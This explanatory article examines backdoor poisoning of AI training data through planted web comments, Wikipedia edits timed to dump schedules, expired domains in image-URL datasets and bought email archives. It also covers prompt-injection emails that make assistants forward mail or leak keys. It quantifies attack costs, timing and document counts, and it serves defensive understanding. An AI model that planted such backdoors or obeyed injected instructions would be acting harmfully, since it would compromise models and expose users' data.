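# Backdoor poisoning of AI models through scraped web pages and collected email

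## How strangers' text becomes training data, and what a backdoor is

Data poisoning means placing text or images in an AI model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word, string or situation appears in the input. That cue is called the trigger, and the model's response to it is called the payload. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might normally write sound code but insert a security hole whenever a particular company's name appears in the file.

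Poisoning attacks are older than chatbots. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, traces them back over fifteen years to security software, and most of the attacks it reviews target programs that sort pictures into classes. The sources of training data have changed since then. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, need more text than anyone could write to order or read through, so developers collect strangers' text from web pages, the comments under them, and lately the mailboxes of companies that have shut down. Some of those strangers may have written their text expecting developers to collect it.

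### From a web page and an email to a model's weights

Suppose somebody posts a comment under a recipe on a cooking site. The site's owner has already decided whether strangers can post there and whether automated collectors may visit. If collectors may visit, a crawler (a program that fetches page after page by following links) may at some point copy the page. Common Crawl, an organisation whose archive of the web anyone can download, does much of this copying once for everybody. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put its share at 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an openly published corpus (the body of text a model is trained on), and at all of those for two other corpora, DCLM and FineWeb.

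The crawler stores the page's source code, including menus and layout instructions. Text extraction removes these and keeps what looks like content, which may or may not include the comments. Simple rules then discard pages from blocklisted addresses and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language filter keeps only pages in certain languages, such as English. A quality classifier, itself a small trained model, scores each document and drops those below a threshold, and deduplication removes copies. These filters mostly judge the document as a whole, so they tend to keep or discard the comment along with the recipe above it. Some developers also have a language model rewrite documents before training, which can remove an odd string of characters but preserve a claim.

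The last step is mixing, in which the developer decides how much of each source to include. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, by Graf and colleagues' count, though people tend to think of it as a major part of any training set.

Email can reach training data by a different route, through the sale of a closed company's data. A stranger's message to an airline employee can sit unanswered in her mailbox until the airline closes. Spirit Airlines, an American discount carrier, stopped flying in May 2026. In August Google won an auction for Spirit's internal business data, including emails and calendars, and in November a bankruptcy judge approved the $10 million sale, according to CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, gives an estimate of 100 million emails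 and reports that Google intends to train AI models on the data.

This archive is also cleaned, but to protect the employees. Google agreed to leave out health data, drug tests and disciplinary records, remove identifying details from the rest, and let an independent assessor review the result. A message that names nobody and mentions nobody's health would presumably pass, even if its author wrote it to poison a model.

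Once a text is in the corpus, software splits it into tokens, chunks the size of a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes from an input. The largest language models have up to a trillion weights, according to *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's federal office for information security.

Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, works by prediction. The model takes in a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then nudges the weights so that the token that did come next gets a little more probability. In symbols, with θ for the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens, pretraining lowers the sum of

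−log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

over the whole corpus. Nothing in that formula refers to who wrote the token, or when, or why. A cook's recipe and a stranger's comment under it count alike, token for token.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does little else reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard outline. The model first trains on a small, carefully written set of ideal answers. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Pretraining uses large amounts of low-quality internet text, while post-training uses a small amount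 of carefully chosen data. But Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may gather instructions and ratings from large numbers of people, any of whom could submit poisoned data.

The airline email might also enter at this later stage. Gizmodo reports that firms that shut down failed startups have begun licensing their clients' chats and emails, and that AI developers use real company data to build simulated workplaces where agents practise office tasks for reward. In such a simulation, the agent reads the email and acts on it, and training adjusts the model's weights according to how well the agent did, not how well it predicted the email's words. Results about poisoned pretraining text may therefore not carry over.

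### Three aims: a backdoor, a shifted belief, general damage

Cinà and colleagues write the poisoned training set as D′ = D ∪ D_p, where D is the clean data and D_p is the planted data. Researchers often measure D_p by the poison count, which is the number of planted documents, or the poison rate, which is their share of the training data (by tokens unless stated otherwise). The two measures can give very different impressions. A hundred planted pages of 500 tokens each contain 50,000 tokens in total. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, a size Vassilev and colleagues cite for a very large model, that is one token in 220 million. Only experiments can settle which measure governs learning, and therefore whether a hundred pages is a lot or very little.

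To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker adds a small pattern, such as a white square, to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The classifier learns to associate the square with that label, and later it assigns any image with the square to that class. Pretraining text has no labels, but the words that follow a string act as its label. If a rare string repeatedly precedes one kind of text, the weights that predict best will link the two.

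A rare trigger also helps hide the backdoor. According to the NIST glossary's entry on trojans, a near-synonym for backdoors, the trigger must be rare in normal operation so that the model performs as usual and users suspect nothing. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could ask thousands of ordinary questions and see nothing unusual. Vassilev and colleagues mention a payload that switches off a model's refusals altogether when a trigger word appears.

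A separate aim is to shift a model's beliefs or preferences, so that it favours a claim, a narrative or a product whenever the topic comes up, for everyone who asks. Graf and colleagues tested this in training experiments. They planted text that favoured one company of a pair, such as Boeing and Airbus, and then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to sentences praising that company than to the same sentences with the names swapped. This kind of poisoning involves no secret cue, so anyone can see the effect, but it is hard to distinguish from an opinion the model absorbed from honest text.

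Poisoning can also make a model worse at everything, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning. They list Tay among real cases of poisoning. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot meant to learn language from its users, but it picked up offensive statements. Broad damage is probably the hardest kind to hide, since a developer's routine tests would show it.

These aims overlap, and researchers draw the lines between them in different places. For example, an attack might make a model answer in nonsense whenever a certain phrase appears. Graf and colleagues classify this as degraded quality, but it has a trigger and a payload, so it is a backdoor by the definition above. The distinction matters because an experiment showing that a given dose of poison shifts a model's preference is weak evidence that the same dose would install a backdoor, and vice versa.

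### What makes the poisoning passive

An employee of the developer could poison the data directly, as could a contractor who trains a model for a client. Cinà and colleagues treat the contractor case separately because the attacker then runs the training. Passive poisoning requires far less access, since the attacker only publishes or sends something and waits for others to collect it.

Graf and colleagues describe an attacker with the powers of an ordinary web user. He has no access to the developer's code, data, machines or weights, and he neither knows nor controls which pages a crawler will visit. His one advantage is being able to test his text on the filtering tools that some developers have made public. Graf and colleagues call his influence "indirect and probabilistic".

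An attacker who plants a page also usually never learns whether anyone trained on it. Openly published corpora are searchable, but commercial developers seldom show theirs. The attacker can wait for a new model and type in the trigger. If the payload appears, he knows the model learned from the page. If it doesn't, he can't tell whether the crawler missed the page, a filter dropped it, the model failed to learn from it, or post-training removed what it had learned. Someone who breaks into a computer gets feedback within seconds and tries again, while someone who plants a page might wait a year for a single ambiguous result. However, publishing a page costs little, and one page in a shared archive such as Common Crawl can reach several developers at once, including some the attacker has never heard of.

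### Five links

For a backdoor planted this way to do anything in the world, five things have to hold.

| Link | What has to happen | Who or what decides it | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | A crawler or a buyer of archives copies the text | Site owners, crawler operators, sellers of data | Measurements of data pipelines, field reports |
| Kept through cleaning | The text gets past extraction, filters, deduplication and mixing | The developer | Measurements of data pipelines |
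| Learned | Training ties the trigger to the payload | The poison count, the model, the rest of the corpus | Training experiments |
| Kept through later training | Post-training leaves the tie in place | The developer | Training experiments |
| Triggered in use | The trigger reaches the finished model and the payload appears | Users, or the attacker himself | Laboratory tests, observation of released models |

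No single kind of study covers the whole table. Training experiments usually start with poisoned data, so they assume the first two links. Pipeline measurements follow text only as far as the corpus. People who watch the live web can see that someone published suspicious text or that a released model produces odd output, but they have to infer what happened in between.

Graf and colleagues span more of it than most, and they did so in two separate pieces. For the first two links they multiply conditional probabilities:

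P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is "injectable" if an outsider can place text on it, and the text is "captured" if it is still there after crawling and extraction. Multiplying the probabilities of these two events gives the inclusion probability, p, which is the chance that an attempt to plant text ends with that text in the final corpus. An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the corpus must attempt about n/p pages. The researchers estimate p at 0.13% for comments on pages in the Common Crawl archive. To avoid harming real sites, they posted nothing and instead replaced existing comments with planted text in stored copies of pages. In a separate experiment, they trained models on data to which they had added measured amounts of poisoned text.

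The first two links apply to each document separately, but the third, learning, depends on how many documents arrive together. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025) in which 250 documents were enough. Multiplying through all five links therefore doesn't give the probability of success. The first two links are used to estimate how many documents arrive, and that number is used to assess the third.

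A strange, repetitive string may be easy for a model to learn but, for the same reason, easy for a cleaning step to remove. Graf and colleagues saw something similar when they had a model rewrite planted documents. The unnatural strings lost their effect, while most of the naturally worded claims survived. Combining the best survival figure from one study with the best learning figure from another might therefore describe an attack that nobody could carry out, because the two figures may belong to different texts.

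### The same email as prompt injection

The message in the airline employee's mailbox could also contain a sentence addressed to any AI system that reads it. If her employer runs an assistant that searches her mail, that sentence could take effect the same afternoon. When she asks a question, the assistant fetches the message along with others, and the model treats the planted sentence as an instruction. Hiding instructions in text that a finished model reads while working is called prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it is possible because these applications feed data and instructions to the model through the same channel. Their examples include an email that gets an assistant to forward private messages to the attacker, and one that spreads by having the assistant mail copies to everyone in the address book.

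When an assistant follows instructions in an email it reads, its weights don't change, so deleting the email removes the instructions. If a developer buys the mailbox years later and trains a model on it, the same email could poison that model, and deleting the original would not undo any effect on the weights. Graf and colleagues warn that undoing poisoned pretraining may require training again from scratch. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes the two attacks by whether the attacker controls part of the training data or a resource that the model takes in at runtime.

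Prompt injection and training-data poisoning also fail for different reasons. A prompt injection needs only one copy, but the assistant has to fetch that copy at the right moment. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this on eleven standard search collections and found that planted text without special preparation never came up for natural questions. When they engineered the text to be found, one email was enough to make a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o leak secret login keys in about 80% of trials. They also cite EchoLeak, a catalogued flaw from 2025 that an attacker could exploit with a single email and no action from the user. A single email in a pretraining corpus is not fetched in this way. It is one document among billions, and unless others like it got in too, it will most likely leave no usable trace.

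The vocabulary in this area can be misleading. Chang and colleagues call their message a "poisoned email" and use "trigger" for the part that gets it fetched. Vassilev and colleagues list "knowledge base poisoning", the planting of documents in the collection an assistant searches, as a form of prompt injection. Neither is data poisoning in the sense used here, since no training takes place. The same is true of a page written to rank well in a web search that a chatbot consults, and of text that gets into an assistant's memory, the notes some systems carry over from one conversation to the next. A planted memory can last for months, but someone can still read and erase it.

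When a chatbot with web access repeats a planted claim, it may have learned the claim in training or just looked it up. A tester can find out which by turning off web search, clearing the chatbot's memory and asking again.

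## Changing web pages that datasets point to or copy

Someone who plants a comment on a web page can't tell whether a crawler will ever visit it. Some datasets remove this uncertainty because their makers announce which addresses they contain or when they copy a site. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) gave the first practical demonstration that an outsider could use such announcements to get chosen material into widely used training data. Earlier researchers had written hundreds of papers about attackers who could already change a training set. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an attacker could gain that ability, and how much it would cost.

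"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" studies two attacks. Split-view poisoning changes the content at a web address after a dataset has listed the address and before others download the content. Snapshot poisoning, which the paper calls frontrunning, edits a public site just before someone copies it, so the copy keeps the edit. The paper measures split-view poisoning on collections of captioned images and snapshot poisoning on the text of Wikipedia.

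### How split-view poisoning works

LAION-5B, a dataset from the nonprofit LAION, covers five billion captioned images that fill several hundred terabytes. Storing and distributing that many images is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems, so the makers of such datasets usually publish only a list of image addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that downloads whatever it finds at those addresses.

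Suppose a bakery's website has a photo of an apple tart. In 2021 a dataset's maker adds the photo's address and the caption "apple tart" to a list and publishes the list. A year later the bakery closes and stops paying for its domain name. Domain names are leased, so anyone can now register this one and serve a different picture at the old address. A researcher who downloads the dataset in 2023 gets the new picture, still paired with the caption "apple tart".

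The new owner can't change the caption or add entries to the list. But he doesn't need to know when anyone will download the listed images, since every download after his purchase gets his picture. He also avoids the dataset maker's filters, which ran before he replaced the tart. Some users filter again after downloading. For example, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a pipeline that discards images below a minimum size. That would not stop a poisoned picture of normal size, and Carlini and colleagues did not test stricter filters.

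### What sixty dollars bought

Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten datasets to find out how many listed images an outsider could take over. They looked up each domain from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They called a domain expired if all four lookups found no such name, and buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded names held by resellers, who tend to charge more, and ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar.

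Seven of the ten datasets pair images with captions, and the three oldest pair celebrities' faces with their names. The last column gives the number of images in 0.01% of each dataset, the share the researchers use as a benchmark.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | 0.01% in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |
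| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 million | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | 227,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 million | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | 127,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 75,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 41,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 1,200 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 330 |
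| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 260 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 10 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 6 |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at roughly a seventh of a cent each. The researchers make the same claim for the other eight datasets, but it looks less certain for the largest, LAION-2B-en, because they estimate only that $1,000 would buy "at least 0.01%" of it.

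Older lists contain more expired domains, but new ones contain some too. COYO-700M was released during the study, and on that day 0.1% of its image links already pointed to expired domains, which someone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken almost a year, long enough for some of the domains added early on to expire.

### Whether anyone still downloads the lists

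Buying a domain works as an attack only if people are still downloading the dataset. To check this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged every request to them for a year. They received about 15 million requests a month, including some from web crawlers and other visitors who were not downloading a dataset.

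The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. For CC-3M, these rules cut the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64. The results table lists a more cautious figure of at least 29 downloads a month for CC-3M, at least 10 for LAION-400M and at least 2 for LAION-1B-nolang. Over the first six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads, across all the datasets, that a malicious owner of the domains could have poisoned.

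This count is convincing because most of these visitors requested the images in the order they were listed, from the first entry to the last. The lists are in random order, so this pattern is hard to explain unless the visitors were reading from the list. 77% of the traffic also carried an identifying string built into img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such lists. The count may be too low, because it misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses.

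### From controlling images to changing a model

The 0.01% benchmark comes from an earlier experiment on three million captioned images, where it is about 300 images. In that experiment, the attacker could also write the captions. Carlini and colleagues poisoned their own copy of LAION-400M to test whether images alone would be enough.

Researchers chose ten object labels, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 dataset entries whose captions contained the word and whose images were on domains they could have bought. In a copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture. In the same way, they substituted each of ten harmless pictures for images in entries that the dataset marks as unsafe. They then trained one OpenCLIP model, a type that learns to match pictures with captions, on the altered copy. The model assigned the unrelated picture to the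 chosen label in 60% of cases. The other attack aimed to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag the harmless pictures, and it worked for about 90% of them.

A thousand images is 0.00025% of LAION-400M, one-fortieth of the 0.01% benchmark, so the benchmark is probably better read as a count of 41,000 images than as a threshold. Souly and colleagues argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that for language models, too, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

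However, each attack worked on only one particular picture, which served as its own trigger. A general-purpose backdoor would use a pattern that an attacker could add to any image, and the researchers did not plant one. They also did not train a language model.

They also did not poison any public dataset. Their servers answered every image request with an error message, so anyone downloading a dataset skipped the entry. On the real web, they measured only their control over addresses and the number of people fetching from them. They showed the changed behaviour in a model they trained themselves and never released.

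To see whether anyone else had already tried this attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, where they had the original images to compare, they found one, and its new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found that 183 million images, almost half the dataset, had been altered by August 2022. Most of these changes are probably innocent, since sites often resize and re-encode images. The researchers checked a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and none looked malicious. This is decent evidence against a large attack before late 2022, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because a thousand swapped images would be easy to miss among 183 million altered ones.

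The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference objected that split-view poisoning works only when a dataset lacks standard integrity checks, and so exposes no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked those checks, including three released after the first version of their paper. Both points seem right, since security engineers have long known how to detect a changed file, but dataset makers had not been using those methods.

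### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Snapshot poisoning doesn't require the attacker to own the website. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but volunteers undo vandalism quickly, about half of it within five minutes, so an attacker who edits at a random time would probably fail.

The weakness is in how Wikipedia's text reaches developers. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies, called dumps, which developers train on. In 2022 the English dumps began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each working through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, at almost the same pace every time. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, also publishes live statistics showing when each dump starts. If t₀ is the start of a dump and t_i is the moment a program reaches article i, then

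t_i ≈ t₀ + (t_i,prev − t₀,prev)

where "prev" marks the previous dump. In words, if a program reached an article five hours into the last dump, it will reach it about five hours into the next one. Carlini and colleagues checked such predictions against the public edit history, and most were within about 30 minutes.

Reverting a bad edit quickly doesn't help if the dump program has already copied the article. The live article and the next dump will have the repaired text, but the current dump keeps the vandalised version. Anyone who trains on that dump trains on the bad edit, even if it was online for only a few minutes.

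To estimate how often an edit would last long enough, the researchers went through all edits made between January 2021 and June 2022 and measured how long each reverted edit had survived. About 32% had lasted more than an hour. They then estimated the share of timed edits that would get into a dump as

A = (1/N) · Σ (1 − r_i) · s_i

Here N is the number of articles and r_i is the probability that someone reverts the edit before the program reaches article i. The term s_i is 1 if the edit definitely comes before the copying and 0 if it might come too late. With the best timing, A is 6.5%. This is far below 32% because the researchers counted every doubtful case as a failure.

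It is more useful to read the 6.5% as the average chance that one timed edit gets into a dump. It is sometimes taken to mean that an attacker could rewrite 6.5% of Wikipedia, but to do that he would have to edit every article once, around a single dump. Carlini and colleagues say that limits on editing speed and bans on offending accounts would likely prevent this. At the average rate, planting 250 documents, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment, would take about 3,800 edits to different articles within roughly a day, which Wikipedia's volunteers would probably notice. An attacker could raise his odds above this average by trying again after a revert or by choosing articles that few people watch.

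Even so, 6.5% is fifty times the 0.13% chance that Graf and colleagues estimate for a planted comment. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of Wikipedia edits, because 0.13% is the chance of reaching the final corpus, while 6.5% is the chance of getting into the dump, before any cleaning.

Wikipedias in other languages are often easier targets than the English one. Carlini and colleagues repeated the estimate for 35 of them and found 22 more vulnerable than English. The median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a page will be copied. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

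The researchers made no edits themselves because they considered test vandalism unethical. Instead, they inferred their results from past edits and existing dumps. They also didn't train a model on a poisoned dump, so the text half of their study has no counterpart to the LAION-400M experiment.

### How much of a corpus Wikipedia reaches

Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger corpus. Estimates of how much training data an attacker could poison today by altering 6.5% of Wikipedia depend heavily on this share. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) puts Wikipedia at 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an openly documented model, and concludes that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in a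 modern corpus, and multiplying that share by 6.5% gives about 0.004%, about one-sixtieth as much.

Part of that gap may come from the units, since a share of documents and a share of tokens can differ a lot. The lower figure is probably closer for current English corpora, which come mostly from web crawls. Both calculations assume that someone edits the whole encyclopedia. If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share, the number of edits an attacker can get away with around the time of one dump is a better guide than either percentage.

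### Whether stored text is safe

Most text corpora contain the pages themselves rather than a list of addresses, so buying a domain after its pages have been copied does not change the corpus. This is a good objection to split-view poisoning of text, and it means the $60 price can't be used to estimate the cost of poisoning a language model's pretraining data.

Stored text can still be poisoned. A Wikipedia dump, for example, preserves any bad edit present when it is made. Common Crawl also stores each page as its crawler found it, but it makes a new archive roughly every month. Someone who takes over a lapsed domain can't change last year's archive, but their text may enter the next one if the crawler returns. Carlini and colleagues consider Common Crawl harder to defend than an image list, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderator to undo a bad change.

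*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that any corpus that draws on Common Crawl, including C4, could then pick up the text. Like planted comments, the text would still have to survive cleaning, a step that split-view pictures largely skip.

OBELICS is a dataset of web documents that mix text and images, but its makers released the images as URLs, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). Someone who bought an expired domain could therefore replace the images it hosted, but not the text of the documents.

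### What has changed since 2023

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' maintainers, six of the ten lists began to include hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether an image has changed. img2dataset also gained an option to check the hashes, which users have to turn on.

LAION-5B, which consists of three of the lists in the table, went offline for an unrelated reason. LAION withdrew it in December 2023 after Stanford researchers reported that it contained links to child abuse images (ABC News, *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*). Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, which also pairs text with links to images. LAION still offers a version of it on the sharing site Hugging Face, in three lists with more than five billion entries in total.

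People still download from lists like these. The pipeline in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* uses img2dataset to fetch images from DataComp, a newer list that was not among the ten. By 3 April 2026 it had processed 372 million of 941 million addresses and was still running. *Theia* (2026) describes a similar effort for Incidents1M, a set of disaster photographs distributed only as addresses. The downloader checks that each image file arrived complete, which would catch a broken download but not a complete file containing a different image. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) warns that people who fetch images this way may be exposed to poisoning.

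Other developers avoid fresh downloads. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports training on copies of CC-3M and Conceptual 12M stored in 2021, because many of the links have since died. A domain bought after 2021 can't affect those copies. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) suggests the more thorough fix of collecting openly licensed images, which a dataset's maker may legally store and distribute. This excludes most images on the web, which carry no such licence.

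Recent counts of dead links don't update the $60 figure, because an address can fail when a site deletes one photo, even though the domain still has an owner and isn't for sale. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) found 1.12 billion valid addresses among the 1.39 billion in one DataComp list, so about a fifth had failed. The closest to a repeat of the price survey is OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*, an informal check of 10,000 domains from October 2023. It also found cheap expired domains that carried substantial weight in the datasets. Since then, registrars' prices have changed, more domains have expired and LAION has replaced its largest lists, so the cost today could be higher or lower than $60.

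## Planting text in comment sections: how much survives data cleaning

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary websites, many of which let visitors write on their pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on such a page would end up in a finished corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances that a page accepts outside text, that the text is captured, and that the filters let it through. This gave the 0.13% inclusion probability quoted earlier, or about one crawled page in 750. The figure applies only to the published cleaning steps used for Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of the openly documented language model Olmo 3.

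### Following a comment through the pipeline

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from 200 archive files of a Common Crawl collection made in late 2025. They looked for the code that common comment systems leave behind and found comments on 3.4% of the pages, or about 6,200. They then swapped planted comments into the stored copies, each a question with an answer, averaging 37.5 words per pair. After they ran Resiliparse, the extraction program used for Dolma 3, 71.9% of the planted comments remained in the extracted text.

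The next steps are the filters described earlier: simple rules, an English filter and a quality filter, whose threshold here depends on the page's topic. The table tracks 100,000 crawled pages through all the steps.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
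| English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together pass 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%. The full calculation, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, gives the 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which hardly matters because the uncertainties discussed below are much larger.

### How many comments 250 documents would take

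To get the 250 documents used in Souly and colleagues' experiment into the corpus, an attacker would have to try roughly 187,000 pages if 0.134% of attempts succeed, or 167,000 if 0.15% do. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

The 187,000 pages are drawn at random from the whole crawl, because the inclusion probability already accounts for only 3.4% of pages having comments. About 181,000 of them have no comments, so an attacker would skip those and post on the other 6,300 or so. If he also skipped pages in other languages, which the English filter would drop anyway, he might need only about 2,600. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Common Crawl's monthly collections hold roughly two billion items each. If 3.4% of those have comments,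 the attacker would have nearly 70 million pages to choose from.

So the raw numbers are worse for defenders than the headline figure suggests. Several other factors help defenders, but HALFLIFE measures none of them.

A page with comments may no longer accept new ones, or may accept them only from registered users. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, allowed posting without an account. If the same share holds in the main sample, an attacker who won't register accounts would have to look through more than 800,000 crawled pages to find the 6,300 he needs.

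The attacker also has to guess which pages a crawler will visit after he posts. The sample included only pages that Common Crawl had already copied, so the estimate doesn't account for the chance that he guesses wrong.

Moderators and spam filters can also remove planted comments. The researchers tested posting only on copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, which they ran on their own machines. The default settings allowed anonymous comments, and there was no moderator. Their automated comments went through, and the one they show came out intact in the extracted text. This shows that the method can work on sites without moderation or bot protection. On the live web, if those defenses removed nine comments in ten before the crawler visited, the 6,300 would become 63,000. If they removed 99 in 100, it would become 630,000. The upper end of the researchers'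 range, a million pages, allows for losing about four comments in five. The true loss could be well above or below that, and the researchers acknowledge that hidden protections may make their estimate too high.

A model might also learn less from 250 pages with poisoned comments than from 250 documents written entirely as poison, because each surviving page would carry only around 37 words of poison inside somebody else's article, or fewer than 10,000 words in total. The same paper's training experiment doesn't settle this, since its smallest dose was 0.001% of all tokens. The final Dolma 3 mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, so at about 50 tokens per comment that dose would require more than a million surviving comments. An attacker would need to post some 30 million to get them, equal to over two-fifths of all the pages with comments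 in a monthly crawl. The claim that comment poisoning is practical therefore depends on Souly and colleagues' count of 250 and gets little support from the paper's own training runs.

### Comparing comments with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%, and conclude that planted comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. The conclusion is probably right, but the two percentages have different denominators.

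*Olmo 3* lists 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks in a pool of 9.97 billion that remained after cleaning. The 0.13%, however, is a share of crawled pages before cleaning. Cleaning cut the web part of Dolma 3 from 252.6 billion pages to 9.7 billion.

The simple rules and the English filter kept 15.4% of all the pages that went into Dolma 3. In HALFLIFE, the same two steps kept 28.8% × 40.4%, or 11.6%, of the pages with planted comments. These pages survive almost as well as pages in general, so if every page with comments had a planted one, they would make up nearly 2% of the documents left after these steps. This rough correction suggests that the comment route is more exposed than it appears in the paper's own comparison.

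But this measures exposure, and an attacker would never use all of it because he would have to post on tens of millions of pages per crawl.

### Why the filters barely react to the comment

Quality filters mostly don't detect planted text. Pages with their natural comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the same kind of pages with planted comments, and Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant.

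The filter could also have favoured the poison. *Olmo 3* reports that Dolma 3's quality classifier was trained with collections of chatbot conversations and of questions with answers as examples of good text, and the planted comments were also questions with answers. The two rates show no sign that this similarity helped the comments pass the filter.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker could use trial and error to make comments more likely to survive. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 a goal, such as spreading a false medical claim, slandering a public figure or confusing a model about which company made it. GPT-4.1 wrote a comment, and the researchers inserted it into a stored page and ran the page through the pipeline. They then gave GPT-4.1 the result and had it try again. Survival did not rise significantly over successive rounds.

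These findings are consistent with each other if a comment's survival depends mostly on the page it appears on. The filters score whole documents, and a few dozen words at the bottom of an article don't change the score much, whether they are honest, malicious or carefully polished. This limits what an attacker gains from better wording, but it also means a developer can't expect these filters to catch planted comments.

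*Anti-AI in the Wild* found much the same with poison that makes up the whole document. The researchers took the training examples from three published backdoor attacks, paired each with its clean original, and ran both through reconstructions of public cleaning pipelines. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived at a higher rate. In one test, a rare trigger word in a set of film reviews lowered survival by 3.4 points, entirely because of a filter that drops text a language model predicts poorly. The published pipelines don't use that filter.

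Deduplication might remove more planted comments than Graf and colleagues could observe. Their step for removing duplicate documents made no difference, which is unsurprising because two recipe pages with the same comment are still different documents. Some developers also remove repeated paragraphs. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus in the same series, reports doing this across its web pages, a step that flagged 19.1% of the text. This could reduce an identical comment pasted on a thousand sites to very few copies.

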